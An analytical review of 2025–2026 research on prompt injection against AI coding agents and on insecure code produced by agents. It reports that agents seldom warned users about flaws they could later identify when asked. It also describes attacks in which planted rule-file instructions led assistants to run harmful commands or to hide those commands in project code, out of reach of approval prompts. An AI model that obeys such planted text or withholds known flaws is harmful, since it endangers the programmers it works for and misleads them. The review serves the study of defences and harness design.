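An IDEsaster attack begins with planted text that misleads the model, but a list of vulnerabilities doesn't show how often that step works. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this for one common kind of file, the rule file, which tells a coding agent how to write code for a particular project, including which libraries to use and how to name files. Many programmers download rule files from public collections, and few are likely to check a long one line by line.

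### The AIShellJack study

The researchers took five rule files from a popular collection and paired each with a public project of between 1,400 and 10,000 lines. Their testing tool, AIShellJack, adds a harmful request to the rule file and opens the project in a coding assistant. It then gives the assistant a normal task, reorganising the code according to the rules, and records the commands the assistant runs over the next three minutes. The 314 harmful requests came from a public library of tests that security teams run against their own defences. They included requests to create a new user account on the computer and to search for stored passwords.

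Liu and colleagues tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with approval prompts turned off, arguing that many programmers work that way. They counted an attack as a success if the assistant ran the harmful command or a recognisable part of it. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found the automatic scoring 99.1% accurate. About nine in ten successful attacks had run in full.

Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the model for the user, ran the harmful commands in 67% to 84% of tests, depending on the project. The study also compared two leading models of the time in both assistants, using one project written in TypeScript.

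| Model | Attack success rate in Cursor | Attack success rate in GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% |
| Chosen by Auto mode | 83.4% | Not tested |

(The paper also gives 76.8% for Gemini in Cursor, but only 73.9% fits its own breakdown of the outcomes.)

Moving from Cursor to Copilot lowers the rate by 17 points with Claude and by 33 points with Gemini. Changing the model shifts it by only 5 points in Cursor and 11 in Copilot, and in opposite directions, so neither model was safer overall. For these two models, the harness mattered more than the choice of model. The study ran each test only once, so the 5-point gap could easily be chance. Including a much more resistant model might also have changed the result, since Dziemian and colleagues found a seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models in their competition.

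However, the harness seems to have had its effect by changing what the model did. Approval prompts were off, so Copilot users weren't being asked to block harmful commands. Gemini requested those commands less often in Copilot than in Cursor, running only ordinary development commands in 45% of tests, compared with 12% in Cursor. Copilot's standing instructions may have made Gemini more cautious, or Copilot may have presented the rule file differently. Liu and colleagues couldn't see the assistants' internal logs, so we don't know which.

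In a smaller set of tests, changing the programmer's request made little difference, and at least 15 of 20 attacks succeeded for each request. The wording of the planted text mattered far more, with different versions succeeding from 0 to 19 times out of 20. The published rates therefore describe one style of attack. The researchers wrote the planted instructions in plain language and did not disguise them, though a real attacker might.

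They also tried planted text that asked the assistant to put the harmful commands into the project's code instead of running them in the terminal. In 277 of 314 tests, the resulting code contained the commands. They would run whenever the programmer started the program, so an approval prompt that covers only the terminal would miss this attack. A sandbox would help only if the programmer also ran the finished program inside it.

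### Why both explanations claim this failure

These failures can be blamed on the model because it receives the programmer's request and a stranger's text from the project files in one stream, and can't reliably separate them. There is also a case for blaming the system, since a misled model does no harm by itself, and the harness around it was designed to put the stranger's file into the input and then run commands without asking the programmer.

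Rule files complicate the first argument because they are supposed to contain instructions. In the main AIShellJack test, the user told the assistant to follow the file. Even a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would still have had to decide whether the user would want this particular instruction followed. That takes judgement, which the models sometimes showed. In one test, Gemini in Cursor warned that a planted task was sensitive and asked the user to review the commands, but it still proposed them. A new employee who found a request to collect passwords in the company's style guide would probably ask about it before acting on it.

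In a later article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers call the problem a "fundamental architectural flaw" because the assistant receives the programmer's request, the project's files and live data from other services as "a single token stream". They describe the root cause as "architectural, not behavioral" and call prompt injection in coding assistants a system security problem, no longer a model safety issue.

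"Architecture" here could mean the model's or the assistant's. The model's architecture accepts a single sequence of tokens, which the maker of a harness can't change. The maker can change the assistant's architecture, which determines what text goes into that sequence and what the model can do after reading it. The article argues that the flaw must be fundamental because attacks succeeded across different tools, models and programming languages. But all the models accept a single sequence of tokens, and both assistants share the same kind of architecture, so the argument doesn't show which is at fault. A safe assistant built from the same models would be much better evidence that the assistant's design is the problem.

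In his 8 December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that developers will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Methods such as marking untrusted text as data can make attacks harder, but he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" them. He suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

He also passes on a simple design rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who publishes a rule file has no right to run anything on the programmer's computer, so under this rule an agent that had read the file couldn't run anything either. The rule would have stopped the AIShellJack attacks on the terminal, but it would also have prevented the agent from running the project's tests.

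### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops today's attacks may fail once attackers study it and change their methods. Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (January 2026) and concluded that such adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences. They also report that most of the 18 defences they examined stop fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks.

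The review contains no experiments of its own, and some of its numbers are unreliable. It gives AIShellJack's top success rate, 84%, as the rate for data theft, but in the original study data theft was the least successful category, at 56%. Its conclusion also uses a similar figure, 85%, for a different measure, the share of attack types that work on at least one major product.

For adaptive attacks, the review relies heavily on *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which is the better source. For example, Maloyan and Namiot report an 89% success rate against a filter called PIGuard, but the figure in the original is 71%. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. Their automated attacks tested a text on the defended system and used the response to write a better one. More than 500 people also attacked the defences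 in an online competition.

Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks, such as managing a calendar or a chat channel, with 629 attack cases. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that emphasise the user's request or mark which text to trust. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters, separate models that look for attacks, failed more than 90% of the time. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

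Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, gave the attack access to the filter's confidence score. Someone who plants a rule file and waits has less information, but can usually get the same assistant and practise on it first. Five team members had also worked on CaMeL, a competing kind of defence, so they had some interest in the result. The attacks still succeeded, though, and the team checked them by hand. Maloyan and Namiot's general conclusion is therefore better supported than their numbers.

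### How far training has lowered susceptibility

Recent models are much harder to mislead, according to system cards, in which developers report their tests of new models. In Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, cited by Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts in each scenario. Anthropic also reports that a closely related model, Mythos 5, achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company.

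AIShellJack's rates of 41% to 84% came from models about a year older. The two tests are too different to compare directly, since AIShellJack had the user tell the assistant to follow the poisoned file. But Anthropic's testers adapted their attacks, unlike the AIShellJack researchers, so much of the improvement is probably real. Other cards mostly show improvement too. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

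But progress hasn't been steady. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding, and that OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If that score is one minus the attack success rate, the success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI's test also used known attacks, the kind that Nasr and colleagues found misleadingly easy to resist. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when the attack comes directly through the chat, but higher ones when it comes through tools and outside content, as it would with a poisoned rule file.

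The same model can also be safe in one setting and easy to mislead in another. VentureBeat compares two results for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attempt in 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time.

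These figures show why the number of attempts matters. If an attack has probability p of succeeding and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.178, an attacker making independent attempts would almost certainly succeed within 30. The actual success rate was lower even after 200 attempts, so the attempts weren't independent, and some scenarios probably resisted nearly all of them. But even an attack that works only 0.5% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

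Some of the protection reported in the cards comes from outside the model. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in a web browser fell from about 31% to 0.5%, but the same approach left Opus 4.6 with a 57.1% rate after 200 attempts at its graphical interface. Independent testing can also give a much worse result than a developer's average, because the average covers many scenarios and an attacker needs only one method that works. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time against Claude Code's default safeguard.

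### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

With CaMeL, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich tried to build a safe assistant from models that outsiders can still mislead. CaMeL uses two models and a conventional program. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an assistant has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

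The first model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program to read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send the message. The second model reads the chat and extracts the address, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the address as a value that the first model never reads.

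A stranger's message in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the model that writes the plan never receives it. The message could still cause the second model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the organisation's rules before each tool call. A rule against sending messages to an address taken from untrusted text would stop this attack, but it would also block the legitimate task, since Bob's real address comes from the same chat.

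CaMeL changes the assistant's architecture, in the second sense above, so that a misled model has less influence, but it makes neither model less susceptible. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on tasks where several agents work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. This is good evidence for the system explanation, because the models stayed the same.

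CaMeL's protection has a gap where one agent passes work to another. In one experiment, three agents were all using CaMeL correctly. The first retrieved information about job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction. The second put a summary of that information into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which reduced the attack's success rate to 0.0%.

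This design is hard to apply to coding. To fix a failing test, an agent usually reads the error message and then decides what to do, but in CaMeL the planning model can't read the message. The program it writes can choose between steps written in advance, but can't add a new one in response to the error. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that plans are also restricted to a subset of Python in which the agent can't define its own functions.

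If the harness passes a rule file to the planning model as trusted text, the AIShellJack attack works again. If it treats the file as untrusted, the planning model never receives the project's conventions. A team could trust only the files it wrote itself, but someone has to enforce that distinction. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes checks that detect tampering with a team's own agent files, but says they don't protect against rule files in a stranger's project. It advises against running agents with terminal access in projects that nobody has reviewed.

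Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces usefulness vary widely. Maloyan and Namiot credit it with provable security on 77% of AgentDojo tasks. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted it to three newer models and found that it completed only 41.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71.5% without a defence. Their version completed none of the tasks on AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark. However, they were promoting a rival system, and their adaptation may have been worse than the original. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness from their extended version of CaMeL tends to shrink as models become more capable, and is modest for the strongest. If so, better models could make a restrictive harness more practical even if they remain susceptible to hidden instructions.

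### EvoSafeHarness and the limits of a fixed benchmark

EvoSafeHarness (Li and colleagues, September 2026) uses AI to write a harness for a particular model and kind of work, instead of giving every model the same defence. It tests each proposed harness, which consists of written policies and code, on ordinary tasks and attacks, then analyses the failures to guide the next proposal. The search has to reward completed work as well as security, since a harness that refused everything would otherwise look perfect.

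On AgentDojo tasks held back from the search, the resulting harnesses had an attack success rate of 0.0% and completed 82.8% of ordinary tasks, averaged across three models. Without a defence, the same models had an average attack success rate of 27.4%, although one of them, GLM-5.2, was already at zero. The harnesses' completion rate on ordinary tasks was 11 points higher than without a defence, probably because the search also improved how the models handled those tasks. The increase therefore doesn't show that security can be added without reducing usefulness. On DecodingTrust-Agent, another benchmark, the success rate of planted-text attacks fell from 40.4% to 7.4%, while usefulness fell by 3.3 points.

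A score of zero on a fixed benchmark is also weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who adapt. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done almost as well on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Li and colleagues ran an adaptive test, but on a different benchmark and with only one model. When the attacker could revise each attack up to 16 times, the success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9%. They call this robust. The rate is much lower than 95%, but 16 attempts is far fewer than the 200 in Anthropic's tests.

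Small samples add to the uncertainty. In the DecodingTrust-Agent tests, one harness for Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped all 35 planted-text attacks on file-system tasks. Even if such attacks succeeded 8% of the time, all 35 would fail about one time in 20.

A harness can also overfit to the tasks used to develop it. To prevent this, EvoSafeHarness has a separate reviewer that rejects rules tied to details such as particular file names. When the researchers removed the reviewer, the harnesses did as well or better on the tasks used in the search, but lost an average of 19.5 points on new ones. With the reviewer in place, the AgentDojo harnesses kept their 0.0% attack rate on AgentDyn and completed 75.0% of its tasks, so their rules also worked outside the benchmark they were developed on. But neither test involved a coding agent with a terminal, which can do damage in many more ways than an agent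 with access to a calendar or chat channel.

The harnesses the search produced also show that the right design depends on the model. Only two of the 15 harnesses for DecodingTrust-Agent kept a check for planted instructions in the text, and both were for Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the five models. The check uses a second copy of the same model, so with a more susceptible model it tends to miss the same attacks that fool the agent. This is the common-mode failure that McDermid and colleagues warned about. All 15 harnesses compared the agent's proposed actions with what the user had asked for. In one test, planted text turned a user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell them. The harness never identified the planted text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

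## Insecure code written by assistants

The harness that blocked the share sale could compare the agent's action with the user's order. That comparison doesn't help when a user asks for a page that displays customer comments and gets one that works but also runs any code a commenter types in, a flaw called cross-site scripting. No attacker has misled the model and no permission is too broad, so this failure seems to come from the model more than any other failure does. Even so, how often it happens depends heavily on the code around the task and the software around the model.

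### Veracode's tests of single functions

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 recent models on 80 small tasks each. In every task, Veracode had removed part of a function and left a comment describing what the missing code should do. The code could be completed securely or with a particular flaw, and the prompt didn't mention security. Veracode's scanner, which examines code without running it, then checked for that flaw. The models passed 56% of the tasks on average, almost the same as the 55% in the company's first report. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%.

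Model size made little difference. Across all of the more than 100 models in the series, those with over 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, and smaller ones 51%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, averaged 56%, against 51% for the others. Models specialised for coding did no better than general ones. If insecure code came mainly from a lack of general ability, the larger models should have done clearly better.

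The overall figure of about half depends partly on which flaws Veracode chose to test, because results varied widely by type. Models passed 87% of the tasks on encryption and 83% of those on SQL injection, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection, in which a user's text can forge entries in a program's records. Since each type had the same number of tasks, the average would have been about 85% with only encryption and SQL injection, and about 14% with only the other two.

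Veracode's explanation for the spread is plausible. The same safe way of writing a database query works in any program, so a model can learn it as a habit. Preventing cross-site scripting requires knowing whether a variable contains text from a user, which is often unclear from a single function. Veracode calls this an "architectural limitation" of models, but its test didn't provide the rest of the program. A human programmer would have lacked the same information, although a cautious one might have treated every doubtful variable as unsafe.

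Agents that build a whole program seem to do much better on these flaws. Tenzai, a security company, had Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin each build the same three applications. According to the programme of AppSec Day Israel (2026), a security conference, the testers found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in any of the 15 applications. The agents could trace where the data came from, and they may have used web frameworks that make displayed text safe by default. They still produced about 70 other vulnerabilities (SecurityWeek counts 69). The tasks differed from Veracode's, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason not to use the 15% pass rate to predict how agents will perform.

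Veracode sells code testing, and its report ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. The company used its own product to score the results, but it chose flaws that the product detects accurately, which should reduce scoring errors. It also discloses that it tested models without the tools and reviews that surround them in practice. Its claim that progress has stalled is reasonably well supported for these 80 tasks. Last year's leader, GPT-5 Mini, passed 72%, about three tasks more than this year's leader.

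### Agents copy the flaws around them

Veracode deliberately left out the surrounding code because it expected models to imitate that code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models imitate the code around them.

In 96 of their tasks, an agent had to build a new web service in a folder next to finished services that it didn't need. The researchers ran these tasks with secure versions of the finished services, with insecure versions, and with none. Compared with having none, insecure services lowered the share of working, secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three agents. Secure services raised it by 4.4 points, making the difference between the secure and insecure versions 7.8 points.

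The gap was much larger in real software. Sun and colleagues took 20 places in five C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred, removed the code there and asked agents to write it again. They ran each task in two versions of the project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. A solution passed if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old error no longer did so. Across five models, the pass rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol passed in 91 of 100 attempts when that code was secure and 42 of 100 when it was insecure.

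The size of that gap isn't typical of everyday work, because the researchers looked for places with similar code nearby and kept only 20 of the roughly 50 they reviewed. Compiling is also a weak test of whether code works. But the direction was the same for all five models, and only the surrounding code changed within each pair, so it is fairly clearly the cause. In the web tasks, flaws that couldn't apply to the new service had little effect, so the agents evidently copy particular patterns rather than simply becoming careless in a poorly written project.

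The size of the gap depended on the agents' instructions. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's existing style, which many teams would consider good practice, the gap in the C and C++ tasks grew to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general reminder about security, reduced it to between 11 and 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol passed every time when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was insecure.

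These results support the system explanation under the test of changing the system while holding the model fixed, because flaws in the customer's old code made the same model write much less secure code. However, old code, like standing instructions, affects security only through what the model writes, and a model that checked a pattern before copying it would be much less affected.

### Knowing about a flaw and avoiding it

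When an agent reproduced the old memory error, Sun and colleagues continued the conversation in two separate copies, asking in one whether the new code contained any bugs and in the other why the agent had written it that way. The three models they questioned this way identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, but had seldom mentioned it when they handed over the work. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it identified the flaw most often when asked (75.8%).

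In most of these failures, the model could find the flaw but did so only when asked, so the problem was propensity more than capability. In the remaining 30%, the model may have been unable to find it.

The 69.9% probably overstates what the agents knew while they were writing the code. Asking about bugs suggests that there are some. The researchers also asked only agents whose code was vulnerable, so we can't tell how often an agent would have reported the same bug in code that didn't have it.

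In 76.5% of cases, the agents' stated reason when asked was that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, these explanations are weak evidence by themselves. But the experiment had already shown that changing the nearby code changes the result, so the explanations are probably right more often than not.

In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) studied the same question by following agents after they had repaired insecure code. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on one open model, Qwen3.6, and chose 14 tasks on which all three had written working but insecure code. They showed each agent the security tests it had failed, without naming the flaw, and the agents repaired the code in 85.7% of cases. Later the agents got other tasks prone to the same type of flaw. In a new session, they introduced it 26.7% of the time, compared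 with 27.5% for agents that had never made the repair.

Guo and colleagues call this a failure of retention, not capability. A model's parameters don't change between sessions, so a lesson carries over only if it is written down and the harness loads it again. All three products had memory features switched on, but no agent used them to record a repair. When the researchers asked for a note, the agents usually wrote one, and the flaw then returned in about 15% of attempts at close variants of the repaired task, compared with 36.7% without an earlier repair. Harness makers could compensate for the model's failure to take notes unprompted by requesting one after every security fix.

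On less similar tasks with the same type of flaw, the agents did no better even when the repair was still in the conversation, so retention doesn't explain every failure. The agents had fixed one function without working out a rule they could apply elsewhere, which is closer to a limit of capability.

The wording of security advice mattered for the same reason. Giving the agents all 218 of OWASP's coding principles lowered the rate only from 27.5% to 24.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Restating the relevant principle for the kind of code being written lowered it to 16.7%, and advice written for the individual task lowered it to 6.9%. The general principles already covered most of the flaws, but the agents didn't turn them into the specific checks the code needed.

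### What the harness adds

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security consultancy IOActive, compared bare models with products built on them. Each received the same 730 coding requests, none of which mentioned security, and automatic detectors scored the resulting code. A score of 100% would mean that every piece of code had adequate protection.

| Model | Bare model | In its developer's coding product | Product with added security instructions |
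|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 63.4% | Not tested |

The Codex app added 19 points to GPT-5.4's score, more than twice the difference between the best and worst of the 23 bare models (62.8% and 54.1%). On these figures, a customer would gain more from a good harness than from changing the model.

The evidence for Claude Code is weaker. Its 7.5-point gain comes from one run of each request, and when Flood repeated a separate test five times, the average model's score varied by 6.65 points between runs. Opus 4.6's score also rose to 61.7% without any product when the request included an instruction to write secure code. Most of Claude Code's gain could therefore come from a few words in its standing instructions. For Codex's larger gain, Flood doesn't separate the effect of instructions from that of tools or repeated checking.

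Some of the study's numbers are unreliable. It gives the average score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places, and the share of vulnerable Python code ranges from 33.7% to 60.5%. The detectors, like Veracode's scanner, don't run the code. StarCoder2, a small open model, had the best score of any bare model, which may mean that simpler code gives the detectors less to flag. The scores in the table are consistent, though, and a 19-point gain is hard to attribute to errors of this size.

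*PRECEPT* compared three harnesses using the same model and no extra guidance. Between 79.7% and 81.9% of the working code was secure, so the choice of product hardly mattered. This doesn't necessarily contradict Flood's comparison of a harness with no harness, because all three products might improve on a bare model by a similar amount. OpenAI also develops Codex for its own models, so Codex's advantages may be smaller with Qwen3.6.

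Guo and colleagues then gave each agent a library of security principles that they had revised automatically after the agent's failures on practice tasks. With the library, 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working code on new tasks was secure, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Each agent's model was unchanged, so this large improvement came from text that a harness could supply.

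The library's security benefit didn't carry over to real projects. On feature requests from public Python projects, only 13.5% of Codex's working code was secure without the library, and 13.0% was secure with a version of the library developed for such tasks. An agent typically made 108 tool calls per request in these projects, compared with 9 on the short tasks. In a third of the failures the researchers examined, the agent never opened the library's documents. Avoiding about half of those failures also required knowledge of how the particular project enforces security, which general principles can't provide.

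### Are human developers any better?

Coding agents often write working but insecure code on realistic tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of a project. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1%.

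Those figures can't show that agents are worse than developers, because every task comes from code in which a developer had left a vulnerability. The original developers' success rate on these tasks is therefore zero. The tasks in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, from which Guo and colleagues took their feature requests, also come from such code. This is a sensible way to find work where security is difficult, but it leaves out the work that developers got right.

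Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers introduce a flaw in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and researchers build a benchmark from those 100. An agent that fails 75 of them has a 75% failure rate on the benchmark, regardless of how it would do on the other 900 tasks. It would be safer than the developers if it failed 10 of those, for a total of 85, but more dangerous if it failed 90, for a total of 165.

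Chen, Huang and colleagues argue in *SecureVibeBench* that earlier benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison because they don't recreate the situations in which people introduced the flaws. Their 105 tasks in C and C++ recreate those situations, so the agent gets a task closer to the one people faced. But the sample still consists of human failures, so it leaves out the 900 tasks that were missing in the example.

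A better approach is to choose tasks regardless of whether the human code was flawed. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) did this with 787,562 functions from public projects. They gave each function's written description to three AI coding models and ran the same scanner on the human and AI versions. The table gives the share of functions in which the scanner found at least one possible vulnerability.

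| Language | Human | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The human code did better than the models' code in Python and much better in Java. In C the shares were similar, but the human code had more of the most serious findings than any model's, mainly because of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The ranking of people and models therefore depends on the language. In Java, the models differed more from one another than the best model did from the human code.

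The comparison pairs human and AI versions of the same functions, but they were written under different conditions. The developers could see the whole project, while the models had only a short description. The human functions may also have been reviewed and repaired over years before the researchers collected them, whereas the AI versions were unreviewed first drafts. Both differences favour the human code. However, the models' functions were about half as long, which left fewer places for a flaw. In Python, code from OpenAI's model had 1.6 times as many findings as the developers' code in total, but roughly three times as many per line.

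Most of the models are also old. As a demonstration, Improta and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and the scanner found possible vulnerabilities in about a third of its answers. But they had deliberately picked tasks that tended to produce problems, so the result can't be compared with the table.

A fair test would give developers and agents the same requests in the same projects, then put both sets of code through the same review by people who didn't know which was which. None of these studies did this. The evidence so far supports the claims that agents often write insecure code when nobody mentions security and that some models' code did worse than published human code in some languages, but not the general claim that agents are worse than developers.

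### Is it the customer's job to catch the flaws?

Companies that make coding agents can reply that generated code is a draft. A careful organisation reviews and tests all code before release, whoever wrote it. On this view, a vulnerability that reaches the public is a failure of the deployment.

Review can catch many of these flaws, but ordinary tests are poor at it, as the gap between working code and secure code in Wu and colleagues' results shows. A team needs security tests or a reviewer who knows what to look for. There may be no reviewer, since Guo and colleagues cite a finding that 58.2% of agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) in popular public projects got no explicit review.

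Where records show the outcomes of agents' proposals, the proposals' effect on security made no difference to whether projects accepted them. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examines agents' pull requests that received no comments or discussion, and reports that 98.53% of them caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. This result is reassuring compared with the benchmark results, and it makes sense because most everyday changes offer little opportunity for a flaw. But a change that fixes one flaw and adds another also counts as no net change. With so few harmful changes in the sample, a modest effect of review would be hard to detect.

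Automatic scanning is cheaper than human review. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write Python code, gave them the findings of two scanners and a reviewing model, and asked them to repair the code. The scanners' findings fell by 57% overall. The differences between models also shrank, from averages of 0.82 to 2.03 findings per task before the repairs to 0.48 to 0.64 afterwards. Which model wrote the first draft would therefore matter less to a customer with this safeguard. But 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding. The scanners that guided the repairs also scored the results, so these figures leave out any flaws the scanners can't detect.

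The harness could also have the agent review its code before handing it over. Sun and colleagues recommend this to harness makers because the agents in their study found most of their own flaws when asked. They also advise developers to train models on projects that contain vulnerable code, and customers to repair old flaws before giving an agent new work. A review step would probably take the least work of the three, because one maker could add it for all its customers.

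A duty to review also works only if the customer is able to review the code. A software company can reasonably accept that duty, but Wu and colleagues cite research in which beginners were the keenest users of "vibe coding", where the user describes a program and the agent writes it. Users who can't read the code can't review it, and may not know that a security test is missing, so their protection has to come from the model or the harness.

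## Experiments that vary the model and the surrounding software separately

Controlled comparisons can show how much of a user's protection comes from the model and how much from the harness. Several research teams ran such comparisons in 2026 with planted attacks, and some of their conclusions conflict. *Trojan Horse* (2026) reports tests that changed either the model or the harness and kept the other fixed. It concludes that the model mostly determines an agent's security and the harness only adjusts it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports tests of a Claude Opus model on the same project in two harnesses. The model detected the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The paper concludes that the harness, not the model alone, drives the outcome.

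The two results are compatible. The test with Opus changed only the harness, so it could show that the harness matters but not that it matters more than the model. Ranking the two would require a study with several models and several harnesses. Which harness did better also depended on the attack. Claude Code did better on one version because it pauses before running commands, which gave the model a chance to respond when it had detected a possible attack. Copilot CLI did better on another version because its standing instructions emphasize security.

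### From chat answers to harmful actions

In an early large-scale comparison, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models the same questions directly and through three simple harnesses. The study involved no attacks and no code, and scored 60,112 answers for bias, truthfulness, flattery and appropriate refusal. One harness gave the model small tools such as a calculator, another had a copy of the model criticise its draft, and the third split each question into parts and combined the answers. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly. The tools and the critic each lowered this by less than a percentage point, while splitting the question lowered it to 68.6%. Part of that drop may come from the test itself, because the splitting step usually left out the multiple-choice options.

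The averages hid large effects of the harness on individual models. On the flattery questions, splitting lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average change across models was only 0.4 points.

Gringras calculates that the harness explains 0.5% of the variation in results. This share is small even for a harness that makes 7 more answers in 100 unsafe, because the variation is measured among single answers, each of which is either safe or unsafe.

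*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) extended the comparison to agents that can do real harm. Its 120 test cases put a personal assistant in a simulated workplace, such as a software team or a law office, with files, email and web pages. Each case contained planted text in an instruction file, an email from a colleague or a web page. An attack succeeded if the agent took the intended harmful action, such as including a password in a report.

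Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the models tested in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, at 40.0%. Its rate was 48.6% in Nanobot, a lightweight alternative, and 45.8% in NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw that runs in a sandbox. Switching harnesses changed Sonnet's rate by at most 8.6 points, while switching models within OpenClaw changed the rate by up to 35 points, from Sonnet's 40.0% to GPT-5.1's 75.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest rate in OpenClaw, 55.0%, which was still higher than Sonnet's rate in any of the three harnesses.

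This comparison favours the model explanation, but Wei and colleagues tried only Sonnet in the other two harnesses, where Gemini might have done better. The most effective kind of attack also changed with the harness. In OpenClaw, planted instruction files succeeded 55.0% of the time and emails 45.0%. In Nanobot, emails succeeded 62.5% of the time and instruction files 50.0%, and in NemoClaw both succeeded 58.3% of the time. A company that tested only OpenClaw and then moved to Nanobot might focus its defences on instruction files when emails were the greater risk.

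The difference between harnesses is also uncertain. If each harness faced 120 separate cases, a gap of 8.6 points or more would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw also don't fit the design's 40 cases per kind of attack, since 33.3% of 40 isn't a whole number. They would fit 24 cases, or 120 runs counted individually instead of by the majority result of three runs per case. The comparison with OpenClaw may therefore mix different tasks or different ways of counting.

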